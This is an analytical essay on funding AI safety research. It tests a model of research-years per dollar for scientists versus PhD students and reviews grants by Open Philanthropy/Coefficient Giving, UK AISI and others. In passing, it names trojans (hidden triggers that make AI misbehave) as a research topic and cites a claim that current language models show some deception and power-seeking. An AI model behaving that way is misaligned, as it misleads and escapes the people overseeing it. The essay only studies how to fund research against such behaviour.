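A QARY (quality-adjusted research year) is 2,000 hours of research, done now, by a research scientist at peak productivity. The scientist has average ability for the machine learning field and works on something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means keeping models from failing on inputs designed to fool them. Every other kind of research counts for more or less than this. For one person, the model adds up a 60-year career:

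> QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI) dt

Scientist-equivalence is the number of hours of a research scientist's work we would trade for one hour of otherwise similar work by another kind of researcher. The model sets it at 1 for scientists, 10 for professors, and 0.1 for both engineers and PhD students. Ability and relevance are exchange rates of the same kind. The benefit of a grant is the person's QARYs with it minus their QARYs without it.

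The post illustrates the formula with an invented program that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a scientist, and would then work on adversarial robustness from year 2 to year 60 instead of something irrelevant to safety. If nobody leaves and later work counts in full, each student adds 0.02 × 58 years = 1.16 QARYs, so the program adds 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

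The full model discounts research by 20% for each year it lies in the future. This reduces the 58 years of work to the equivalent of 2.9 years of work today, and the program's 58 QARYs per $1 million to 2.9.

### Why the student loses

The scientist baseline costs $500,000 for one year, and the student baseline costs $250,000 for five years. Both researchers have ten times the average ability and work on trojans, which are hidden triggers that make an AI system misbehave. In the model, this topic is ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Each researcher would work on something irrelevant to safety without the funding, and the benefits end when the funding ends.

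The first and last benefit rows in the next table follow from the post's inputs and results. The middle benefit row applies the 20% discount continuously.

| | Scientist, one year | PhD student, five years |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| Before adjustments for time and productivity | 1 × 1 × 10 × 10 = 100 QARYs | 5 × 0.1 × 10 × 10 = 50 QARYs |
| After the 20% yearly discount | 90 QARYs | 30 QARYs |
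| After productivity and departures (the published result) | 84 QARYs | 8.7 QARYs |
| Published result per $1 million | 168 (rounded to 170 in the post) | 35 |

Before the adjustments, the two are equally cost-effective, at 200 QARYs per $1 million, because a year of the student's work costs a tenth as much as a year of the scientist's and counts for a tenth as much.

The adjustments then put the scientist ahead by a factor of 4.8. The discount accounts for a factor of about 1.5, because the scientist does all the work in the first year, while the student's fifth year counts as 37% of a year of work done today. Lower productivity early in a career and the chance of leaving AI account for the remaining factor of 3.2.

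Readers also had trouble seeing where the 84 and the 8.7 came from. One of the model's builders replied in the comments with a rough calculation for the student: 100 × 0.5 for productivity × 0.1 × 5 years × 0.5 for the discount = 12.5. The builder said that correcting the rough numbers lowers this to 8.4, slightly below the published 8.7. But a 20% discount averages 0.6 over five years, which would raise the rough answer to 15. To reach 8.7, productivity and departures together must average about 0.29, rather than the 0.5 in the reply.

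### The tenfold ability

Another reader found that every ability setting in the model's code equals one, and asked where the tenfold ability came from. A reply elsewhere in the comments confirms that the factor of 100 is ten for relevance times ten for ability, assuming the funder selects someone ten times better than average. The reply does not explain where the code applies this assumption.

The published totals include the tenfold ability multiplier, without which a scientist would produce about 8.4 QARYs in a year on trojans instead of 84. The multiplier doesn't affect the choice between the scientist and the student, since it applies to both, but it matters much more when comparing the baselines with the post's other programs, whose participants have roughly average ability. The model gives a student group at a top university 140 QARYs per $1 million. Without the multiplier, the scientist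 would drop from slightly above that figure to 17.

### How much a student's year is worth

The two baselines would tie if the student's scientist-equivalence were 0.48 instead of 0.1 (or 0.49, using the rounded results of 170 and 35). The post tests changing the gap between scientists and other researchers by a factor of about 3.2. Multiplying the student's scientist-equivalence by that factor raises it to 0.32 and the student's result to 110 QARYs per $1 million, still below the scientist's 168.

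The model applies the productivity adjustment in addition to the weight of 0.1, so an average year of the student's work is worth about 3% of a year of the scientist's, even before the time discount. At the model's prices, the two would be equally cost-effective if that figure were 15%. The earlier assumptions about students and nonprofit researchers, which include the time each spends on research, give 33%.

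According to one of the replies, the tenfold gap is broadly consistent with how selective scientist jobs are, and citations would suggest an even larger gap. That argument makes sense for average PhD students, many of whom never become research scientists. It is less convincing for a student the model assumes is ten times as able as the average researcher, because a funder who can find such a person has already done much of the selection.

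A donor could also count the student's inexperience twice, since choosing 0.1 by comparing a typical student with a typical scientist already allows for it. If the weight covers inexperience and the student doesn't leave, the total is about 30 QARYs, or 121 per $1 million. The scientist would still be ahead, but by a factor of 1.4 instead of 4.8.

### Roles and institutions

The baselines compare two roles rather than two kinds of institution, since a university can hire a research scientist and a nonprofit can take on a PhD student. University grants also often pay for postdocs, but the model doesn't include a weight for them. A postdoc costs about $108,000 a year on a capped grant. If the postdoc is as productive for their role as the $500,000 scientist is for theirs, the two would be equally cost-effective at a postdoc weight of 0.22.

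The professor's weight matters even more. Suppose a professor with the same tenfold ability spends one hour a week for five years supervising the student's trojans research. That time adds up to an eighth of a working year, but at a weight of 10 it is worth about 75 QARYs after the discount, nearly nine times the student's own output. The student grant would then be clearly better than funding the scientist, provided the professor would otherwise have done nothing relevant to safety. If the time would have gone to equally relevant research, the supervision adds nothing, and the grant is worth only the student's own 8.7 QARYs.

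The easy win isn't credible because a professor's weight of 10 presumably reflects the work of the students they direct, so adding it to the student's output counts some research twice. But leaving supervision out, as the baselines do, ignores the time it takes from the professor, the scarcest person in a research group. A donor who uses the model for a university grant should first decide whether to count the professor's influence in the professor's weight or the student's.

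### Current prices and displaced work

The model's cost for the student is low. At $100,000 a year, close to the current cost of an MIT student on a capped grant, the same 8.7 QARYs cost $500,000, and the result falls to 17 QARYs per $1 million. The model's cost for the scientist is higher than the middle estimate of $335,000 for a nonprofit researcher. At $335,000, the scientist's 84 QARYs come to 251 per $1 million, and the scientist's lead over the student grows to a factor of 14.

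The next table shows the results of changing the prices, the value of a year's work, or both. In the second row, we use the earlier assumptions that a student supplies 0.3 standard years per calendar year and a nonprofit researcher 0.9. We keep the model's values for discount, relevance and ability, but don't adjust separately for productivity or departures.

| QARYs per $1 million | Model's prices ($50,000 and $500,000 a year) | Current prices ($100,000 and $335,000 a year) |
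|---|---|---|
| Model's value of a year's work | Student 35, scientist 168 | Student 17, scientist 251 |
| Earlier value of a year's work | Student 362, scientist 161 | Student 181, scientist 241 |

The student is more cost-effective only if we use both the model's low price and the earlier, higher value for a year's work. A donor who takes the 35 and 168 as support for nonprofits is relying on a very low estimate of the value of students' work. If the donor replaces only that estimate, the comparison still depends on 2023 guesses about prices.

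The scientist baseline also assumes that none of the safety work would have happened without the grant. If half of it would have happened anyway, the scientist adds 42 QARYs, or 84 per $1 million, which is still 2.4 times the student's result. The two would tie if 79% of the scientist's work, but none of the student's, would have happened anyway. The opening comparison assumed the opposite pattern, with grants causing half of the university research and three quarters of the nonprofit research. With those shares, the student adds 17 QARYs per $1 million and the scientist adds 126.

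### The choice of discount

The post argues for a 20% discount because early work in a new research area can shape later work. It suggests that if mechanistic interpretability had started a year earlier, the area might now have 20% more researchers. Growth in the whole field implies a similar rate. The estimated number of technical safety researchers doubled between 2022 and 2025, so if the value of one researcher's contribution is inversely proportional to the size of the field, it falls by about 21% each year.

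According to the post, 30% is also plausible, and shorter AI timelines would raise the rate. The post acknowledges the opposing view that the most useful safety research will need more advanced models and better concepts than exist today. But it argues that current language models already show some deception and power-seeking, and that methods for testing models should carry over to later ones.

With no discount, the scientist's lead shrinks to about three to one. For the student to catch up, each year's research would have to be worth roughly 40% to 60% more than the previous year's, which hardly anyone who worries about advanced AI arriving soon would accept. These figures are approximate because they depend on how quickly the student's productivity rises.

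Another problem is that the model discounts research but not money, although a donor who pays a student year by year still has most of the $250,000 after the first year. If the donor would otherwise spend that money on next year's research, which is also worth 20% less, then next year's dollars should count for 20% less too, and the discount favors neither person.

At current prices and with the earlier value of a year's work, treating money this way makes the student more cost-effective, at 300 QARYs per $1 million compared with 269 for the nonprofit researcher. A donor who has to commit all five years' money at the start doesn't get this benefit.

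### Adding the student's later career

The student baseline ends with the PhD, but the model's results for undergraduates include their later careers. This is one reason undergraduate research stipends score 340 QARYs per $1 million, almost ten times the figure for the PhD student, even though the PhD student is much closer to becoming a researcher. Another reason is that stipends cost far less per person. A fair comparison has to include the PhD student's career after graduation.

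The model values an average graduate at 0.67 scientists:

> 0.67 ≈ (chance of becoming a scientist × 1) + (chance of becoming a professor × 10) + (chance of becoming an engineer × 0.1)

For example, the model gives this answer if a graduate has a 15% chance of becoming a scientist, a 5% chance of becoming a professor and a 20% chance of becoming an engineer, though these figures are invented. In that case, the 5% who become professors account for three quarters of the value. The training benefit could therefore be much smaller for a student who has no interest in becoming a professor.

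Suppose the graduate keeps the tenfold ability and relevance, works at peak productivity and never leaves. From year 5 to year 60, the discounted later work is then worth

> 0.67 × 10 × 10 × ∫₅⁶⁰ 0.8ᵗ dt ≈ 98 QARYs

This is a maximum, since new graduates aren't at their peak and some of them leave. Half of the total comes from the first three years after graduation.

If the grant caused 10% of the student's later work, the student's total would rise from 8.7 to 18.5 QARYs, or 74 per $1 million. We assumed earlier that the grant raises the chance of a safety career by 15 points, and counting that as 15% of the later work gives 94 per $1 million. To match the scientist at the model's prices, the grant would have to cause 34% of the later work. That share rises to 77% if the student costs $100,000 a year. If the scientist also costs $335,000, the student falls short even if the grant caused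 all of the later work.

The share needed for a tie also depends heavily on the discount. The next table uses the model's original prices.

| Yearly discount | Student's later work, at most | Share the grant must cause for a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 374 QARYs | About 9% |
| 20% | 98 QARYs | 34% |
| 30% | 32 QARYs | No share is enough |

The grant should get credit for the student's later safety career only if the student would otherwise have stayed out of the field, which is rarely a safe assumption about someone who joins a safety group. A donor could still assume that the baseline student would have done no safety research without the grant. About half to two thirds of CHAI's former PhD students stayed in safety, and crediting the grant with just under half of the later work would give 220 QARYs per $1 million, more than the scientist baseline.

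The scientist's later work should count in the same way as the student's. A year spent on trojans could lead the scientist to stay in safety, and that work is worth at most 358 QARYs from year 1 to year 60. If the grant causes 10% of each person's later work, the scientist's result rises to 240 QARYs per $1 million, compared with 74 for the student. The student never comes out ahead when the same percentage is used for both, because the scientist's later work starts four years sooner and counts for more.

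A PhD probably shapes a career more than one year in a job does, so the student may deserve a larger percentage. If the scientist gets 10%, the student needs 52% for a tie. A scientist who was already committed to safety should get little credit for later work, but some of the work during the funded year might also have happened anyway.

### What reverses the ranking

Reasonable people disagree more about relevance than about any other input. According to the post, switching between two plausible views of which topics matter could change a program's estimated impact by three orders of magnitude. If the student and the scientist both work on trojans, a change in relevance affects both results equally. But if the student works on trojans and the scientist works on something only twice as relevant as adversarial robustness, the student comes out slightly ahead. A donor who knows what each would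 work on may learn more from comparing the topics than from refining any of the other inputs.

Changes that are too small to reverse the ranking alone can reverse it together. At the model's prices, neither a student weight of 0.3 nor credit for 20% of the student's later work is enough by itself. With both, the student reaches 183 QARYs per $1 million and passes the scientist, provided that the scientist gets no credit for later work.

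The table changes one input at a time unless noted, and keeps the model's original prices except where it tests a different price. The last column is a judgment.

| Input | Model's value | Student wins if it is | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's scientist-equivalence | 0.1 | Above 0.48 | Possible for an exceptional student |
| Student's cost per year | $50,000 | Below about $10,400 | Only if someone else pays most of the cost |
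| Scientist's cost per year | $500,000 | Above $2.4 million | Very unlikely at a nonprofit |
| Relevance of the scientist's topic, with the student's at 10 | 10 | Below 2.1 | Quite possible |
| Share of the scientist's work that would happen anyway, with none of the student's | 0% | Above 79% | Possible if the nonprofit has large reserves |
| Yearly change in the value of research | 20% fall | A rise of more than about 40–60% | Very unlikely |
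| Share of the student's later work that the grant causes, with no credit for the scientist's | 0% | Above 34% | Possible if the student would otherwise leave safety |
| The same, with 10% credit for the scientist's later work | 0% | Above 52% | Unlikely |
| Equal credit for both people's later work | 0% | Never | Not possible |

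## What large donors have said and done

No large donor seems to have published an estimate of how much safety research $1 million buys at a university compared with a nonprofit. Donors have announced how much they gave and explained individual grants, though the explanations include only what they were willing to say in public. The amounts are harder to interpret, since a donor might give more to nonprofits because they do better work or only because they can use larger sums.

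### The early case for academics

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* why Open Philanthropy, which he co-founded, would make AI a major priority. The few groups focused on AI risk were mostly connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and few of their staff had experience in mainstream AI research. Academics had that experience but little incentive to study the risks. Karnofsky wanted top AI researchers to take leading roles in the work.

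Karnofsky also worried that people might take work on AI risk less seriously if Open Philanthropy promoted research without enough input from leading researchers. His case therefore depended on academics' expertise and their standing with colleagues, and he didn't argue that their research was cheaper.

Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers outside its close contacts for a conversation, and 25 had agreed by the time the effort was written up. Most seemed to support its goals but had spent little time on the subject, so a grant to one of them may lead to safety work that wouldn't otherwise happen. The sample was probably friendlier than the whole field, because a few prominent researchers who might have been very skeptical declined to talk.

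Karnofsky named academic centers, calls for proposals, workshops and grants to individuals as ways to pay for technical work. He also planned to fund existing groups focused on AI risk and thought some of them could use much more money.

The largest early result was CHAI, the safety group at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* announced $5,555,550 over five years for the center, led by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks. Open Philanthropy hoped CHAI would make it easier for researchers to learn about safety, let those already interested spend more time on it, and establish safety as part of AI research.

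It added that philanthropists who had built new fields had very often funded academic centers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because those who tried and failed may have funded them just as often.

The announcement is unusually detailed about what would have happened without the grant. Russell had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from a US defense research agency and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, but had already committed most of it or soon would. He didn't plan to announce a center without substantial new money. He had also applied to NSF for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but Open Philanthropy didn't wait for the answer. There was little risk of displacing NSF's money, because the two grants together would have provided only about $2 million a year and Russell thought the center could eventually spend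 $7 million a year.

Open Philanthropy gave a 50% chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think the center had a reasonably good reputation. The forecast covered growth and reputation, which were the stated purposes of the grant, but not whether CHAI's research produced useful results.

Open Philanthropy's grant amounts don't show a consistent preference for universities. In 2016, after its unenthusiastic review of MIRI's papers, it gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, less than half of CHAI's $1.1 million a year. But by the end of 2017 it was giving MIRI $1.25 million a year, slightly more than CHAI.

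Open Philanthropy continued to support CHAI. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019) records another $200,000 over two years for graduate students and postdocs. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) records a renewal of $11,955,246 over five years for more research and student training. The yearly amount more than doubled, so Open Philanthropy was presumably satisfied with CHAI's work.

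### The 2025 call for proposals

By 2025 the field was much larger, and Open Philanthropy invited applications in 21 research areas. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months, and said it could spend substantially more if the applications were good enough. Its grants usually ranged from $50,000 to $5 million.

Open Philanthropy invited people who had "barely thought about" the topics, because it had seen many researchers switch to safety in recent years and produce useful work. It thus gave a reason for funding academics in other fields, though Myers's medical data support a less hopeful view of changing topics. It gave no figures for how many researchers had switched or what that had cost.

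The call also covered start-up packages for new academic labs. New professors could apply, as could people still looking for a faculty job, even if they might join a company instead. A start-up package reaches professors before their labs have settled on topics, when changing direction is easiest.

Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for new research institutes outside universities and new teams at existing organizations than for other applicants, and put them through more checks. It didn't give its reasons, but one plausible explanation is that a new professor already has a salary, an office and a department that handles payroll, while a new institute has to arrange all of these. If the research fails, the university still has a professor who can try something else.

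Open Philanthropy was more cautious about new institutions than about nonprofits in general, since established nonprofits didn't face the higher bar and could ask for general support. But a new professor's lab didn't face the higher bar either, despite also being new, which was the closest the call came to favoring universities.

### The large grants of 2026

A year later, the same funder, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, was looking for people to start new institutes. It says that most of the grants above $20 million it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. The table lists the grants it highlights alongside the three for CHAI.

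| Recipient | Type | Amount | Years | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI, 2016 | University | $5.6 million | 5 | $1.1 million |
| CHAI, 2019 | University | $0.2 million | 2 | $0.1 million |
| CHAI, 2021 | University | $12.0 million | 5 | $2.4 million |
| Redwood Research, 2026 | Independent | Over $70 million | 2 | Over $35 million |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Independent | $68 million | 3 | $22.7 million |
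| Resolution, 2026 | Independent | $108 million, plus up to $52 million | Not stated | Not stated |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute, 2026 | Independent | $10 million to start | Not stated | Not stated |

The three CHAI grants total $17.7 million over about a decade, roughly what Redwood will now receive every six months. Epoch AI mostly measures trends in AI rather than developing safety methods.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million to Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute. Resolution works on mathematical theory and careful experiments about alignment. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the total depends on hiring and on how much compute the group needs. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now.

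*Resolution (fka Sequent)* gives a target of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Assuming the $108 million base lasts three years, it comes to $900,000 per person per year for an average staff of 40, or $450,000 for 80. Both exceed the $335,000 assumed earlier for a typical nonprofit researcher. Compute probably explains much of the difference, since Resolution wants to automate part of its research, but Resolution also plans to pay its staff well above normal university and nonprofit salaries.

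The same $108 million would pay for 1,000 postdoc-years at MIT's minimum salary and capped overhead. To spend it that way, Coefficient Giving would need about 100 professors who could each supervise two more postdocs for five years. Resolution accepts that good research will continue at "academic speed" but argues that this won't be enough because AI companies are moving too fast. Resolution was advertising jobs at the time, so it had a strong incentive to stress the contrast.

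Stan reported in early September that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant, about half of Coefficient Giving's figure. The $36 million may be roughly one year's funding, an earlier grant, or the first part of the new one. Neither source explains the difference, and adding the figures together could count the same money twice.

At $35 million a year, Redwood would have five times the annual funding it had for its own work in its first two years. That would cover about 100 researchers at $335,000 each, excluding any large compute bills. Redwood's chief executive reportedly regretted how fast the group grew the first time, so a donor might want to know what it plans to do differently.

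Coefficient Giving can now act quickly. It approved an initial $10 million for Tsimerman's Mathematical AI Safety Institute 12 days after the first conversation. The institute aims to quantify AI risks with precise, reusable methods. Hemmadi (2026) reports that Tsimerman, a professor at the University of Toronto, had already taken leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Daniel Murfet, one of Resolution's founders, gave up a tenured job for safety research. A few years ago, both could have been candidates for a university grant.

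*Project Tailwind* describes a program through which Coefficient Giving hopes to find more founders. It argues that nobody has taken responsibility for some basic AI safety problems, whereas aviation has incident investigators, medicine has trial regulators and finance has independent auditors. Coefficient Giving offers founders $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, then $2 million to $20 million to launch an organization over the next 18 to 36 months. Founders can apply for the next stage after three months if their idea is going well. Coefficient Giving will also consider giving $20 million to $200 million or more to groups that are ready to grow.

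Coefficient Giving's higher bar in 2025 is consistent with its search for founders in 2026, because it may be trying to attract more good proposals for new institutes while still rejecting most of those it receives.

### How the reasoning changed

Coefficient Giving gives two main reasons for spending more and faster on AI, and neither is that university research has disappointed it.

One consideration is how soon transformative AI might arrive. In 2016 Karnofsky thought there was at least a 10% chance of it within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He thought philanthropy was especially good at providing steady, long-term support for growing fields. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grantmaking now thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, citing faster technical progress, AI companies' revenue and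 personal experience with the tools. Shorter timelines favor funding postdocs over new PhD students, but they don't rule out funding universities. Coefficient Giving also says most of its work is worth doing even if AI takes longer.

The other reason is that Coefficient Giving expects money from new donors and wants organizations to start growing before it arrives. In principle this applies to universities too, since they are slow to hire professors. But one more grant can't expand a professor's group from ten people to 100, while a nonprofit can at least attempt such growth.

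Building early is risky if the expected donors never appear. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter cites an AI model's estimate of 10% and would guess higher. Chen, who notes that Anthropic has now gone public, suspects that existing funders also have much of their wealth invested in AI. If so, such a fall could leave Resolution's only funder with less to give when new donors also failed to appear, while tenured professors would still have their salaries.

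### What a grant costs in staff time

Coefficient Giving calls staff time the main limit on its impact. Karnofsky had already written in 2016 that senior staff time was scarcer than money, and that funders could make few AI grants without a lot of preparation. Coefficient Giving has since shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator.

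The staff time a grant takes per dollar depends heavily on its size. The Alignment Project, the UK-led fund for outside researchers, illustrates the work behind many small grants. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Its staff helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets, then expert reviewers and a board assessed the full proposals.

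If each application takes one hour to read, each shortlisted proposal another 15 hours, and each funded project 10 hours to manage, the total is 2,915 hours. These inputs are guesses. The estimate for the large grant in the table is based on two people working full-time for six weeks, the time Resolution's grant took from first conversation to confirmation, and then spending 120 hours on follow-up. The assumed time for a university center of CHAI's size is 100 hours. The last column values an hour at $5,000, based on the earlier estimate that a day of a scarce grantmaker's time is worth $40,000.

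| | Staff hours | Money granted | Hours per $1 million | Value of staff time per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 projects from an open call | 2,915 | $34 million | 86 | $430,000 |
| One university center | 100 | $12 million | 8 | $42,000 |
| One large new organization | 600 | $160 million | 4 | $19,000 |

The $34 million is the Alignment Project's full £27 million. UK AISI describes this as the total available, not the amount for the first 60 projects, so the true number of hours per $1 million is probably higher.

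In the opening comparison, $1 million added 3.5 standard years at the university and 3.25 at the nonprofit, including training and influence. When staff time is counted as a cost, $1 million adds 2.4 standard years as university grants made through an open call, 3.2 at the large independent organization, and 3.4 at the university center. Staff time is therefore a reason to prefer large grants, and it counts against universities only because most professors' groups are small.

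A donor whose staff aren't scarce can mostly ignore this. At an ordinary $500 an hour, including outside reviewers' fees, the open call costs only about 4% more than the large grant. The figures also assume that everyone involved could otherwise be granting money at Coefficient Giving's rate, which isn't true of an expert reviewing proposals over a weekend.

Spending longer on the largest grants may also be worthwhile. Another 200 hours of a grantmaker's time would cost $1 million at the high rate, or 0.6% of Resolution's $160 million. If those hours improved the grant by even 1%, they would be worth the cost, provided that the delay did little harm. Making $52 million conditional on hiring and compute needs partly serves the same purpose, because it lets Coefficient Giving see whom Resolution hires before paying for more.

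Coefficient Giving is also training more grantmakers. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* lets fellows work as junior grantmakers on Coefficient Giving's technical safety team. They help investigate grants, look for new organizations to start, and draft parts of future calls for proposals. Writing a call usually takes a long literature review and advice from many outsiders, so it uses staff time before anyone applies.

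### Passing the work to a regrantor

Regranting lets a large funder make one decision and leave the smaller ones to people who know the researchers. Open Philanthropy gave $12 million to the nonprofit FAR AI for a program that supports academics and independent researchers. FAR AI's *Grantmaking* lists four projects, led by researchers at Berkeley, UC Santa Barbara, the University of Maryland and ETH Zurich.

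Counting Open Philanthropy's grants by recipient would show $12 million for a nonprofit and nothing for universities, although all four listed projects are at universities. The table's figures for Coefficient Giving could also mislead, because they cover only highlights of its 2026 grants. The four listed grants total up to $308 million, nearly a third of the $1 billion Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year, and all of it goes to independent groups. But it could also have given 200 professors $500,000 each, $100 million in total, without any of those grants being large enough to mention. A fair comparison of university and nonprofit funding would have to include every grant from the year and count regranted money under its final recipient.

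Regrantors can run short of staff too. FAR AI has limited capacity to evaluate applications, so it considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record. It plans open calls later. Nominations save time, but they favor professors the nominators already know, who may also be the most likely to find money elsewhere. Funding an unknown professor in a neighboring field might be more cost-effective, but that professor is less likely to be nominated.

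With the hours assumed above, giving $12 million to a regrantor takes a funder about as much staff time as funding a university center. The funder would do better than running its own open call as long as the regrantor kept less than about 27% of the money for its own costs and chose equally good projects. This estimate overstates the benefit if the regrantor's staff are as scarce as the funder's, since a senior researcher at FAR AI, for example, would have less time for FAR AI's own research while reviewing outside proposals.

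The Alignment Project has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Members of the team that ran it have founded Resolution. People who can judge 100 alignment proposals could often lead an alignment project themselves, and a large grant let some of this team do so. Resolution has a small regranting budget, so the founders may continue to fund outside researchers.

UK AISI highlights three of the first 60 projects. One is at LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, which is building an AI system meant to be safe by design. In another, economists from Yale and MIT are working on how to design rules and incentives for AI systems. In the third, Stanford researchers are testing a way to make the results of training more predictable. Two of the three are at universities, which fits UK AISI's aim of drawing in mathematics, economics and cognitive science, but three hand-picked examples can't show how UK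 AISI split the money.

### Reasons other donors give

OpenAI, which gave about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million, has argued for outside research in general. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that no single organization can make advanced AI safe, so the company wants to support ideas that people can pursue outside the leading companies. Business Today quotes the company's view that outsiders can explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap". OpenAI also wants research that would still matter if today's main methods stop working.

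Those are good reasons to fund theory, which universities do well. OpenAI reserves the work that needs the most compute and the best models for companies, but it doesn't say whether professors or nonprofits should do the outside work. This division of work also suits OpenAI, because outside theorists are less likely than METR to ask for its internal records.

Schmidt Sciences offers grants sized for a professor's research group. *Funding* (2026), a directory of AI safety funders, lists the Schmidt Sciences program for the science of trustworthy AI, with grants of up to $5 million, and its interpretability pilot, with grants of $300,000 to $1 million. Both calls closed in May 2026. Schmidt Sciences also funds work outside universities. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names it among the main supporters of the nonprofit's expansion, along with Coefficient Giving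 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks outside recommenders which applicants to support. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) describes serving as a recommender three times. Zvi struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021, but there were plenty by 2024 and even more in 2025, when many were outgrowing what the fund could support. If Zvi is right, the bigger constraint on donors shifted between 2021 and 2025 from finding good nonprofits to finding the money to fund them.

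Zvi spent far more than the required hours on the fund's last two rounds but still couldn't seriously investigate every promising applicant, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb. A recommendation from the fund is therefore weaker evidence than a full investigation. Zvi advises anyone giving a substantial amount to do their own research in proportion to the sum, and small donors to check only as much as is worth their time.

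The Long-Term Future Fund supports individuals and small projects, so it can pay researchers who work for neither a university nor a nonprofit. *We're building grantmaking.ai* argues that many such projects will miss out as new money arrives, because established funders are better suited to large grants, repeat recipients and people they already know. It describes applicants sending the same information to five funders on slightly different forms, while donors can't tell whether a project is fully funded or needs $30,000 to keep running for another quarter. The post is promoting a public database of funding opportunities, which it proposes as the remedy.
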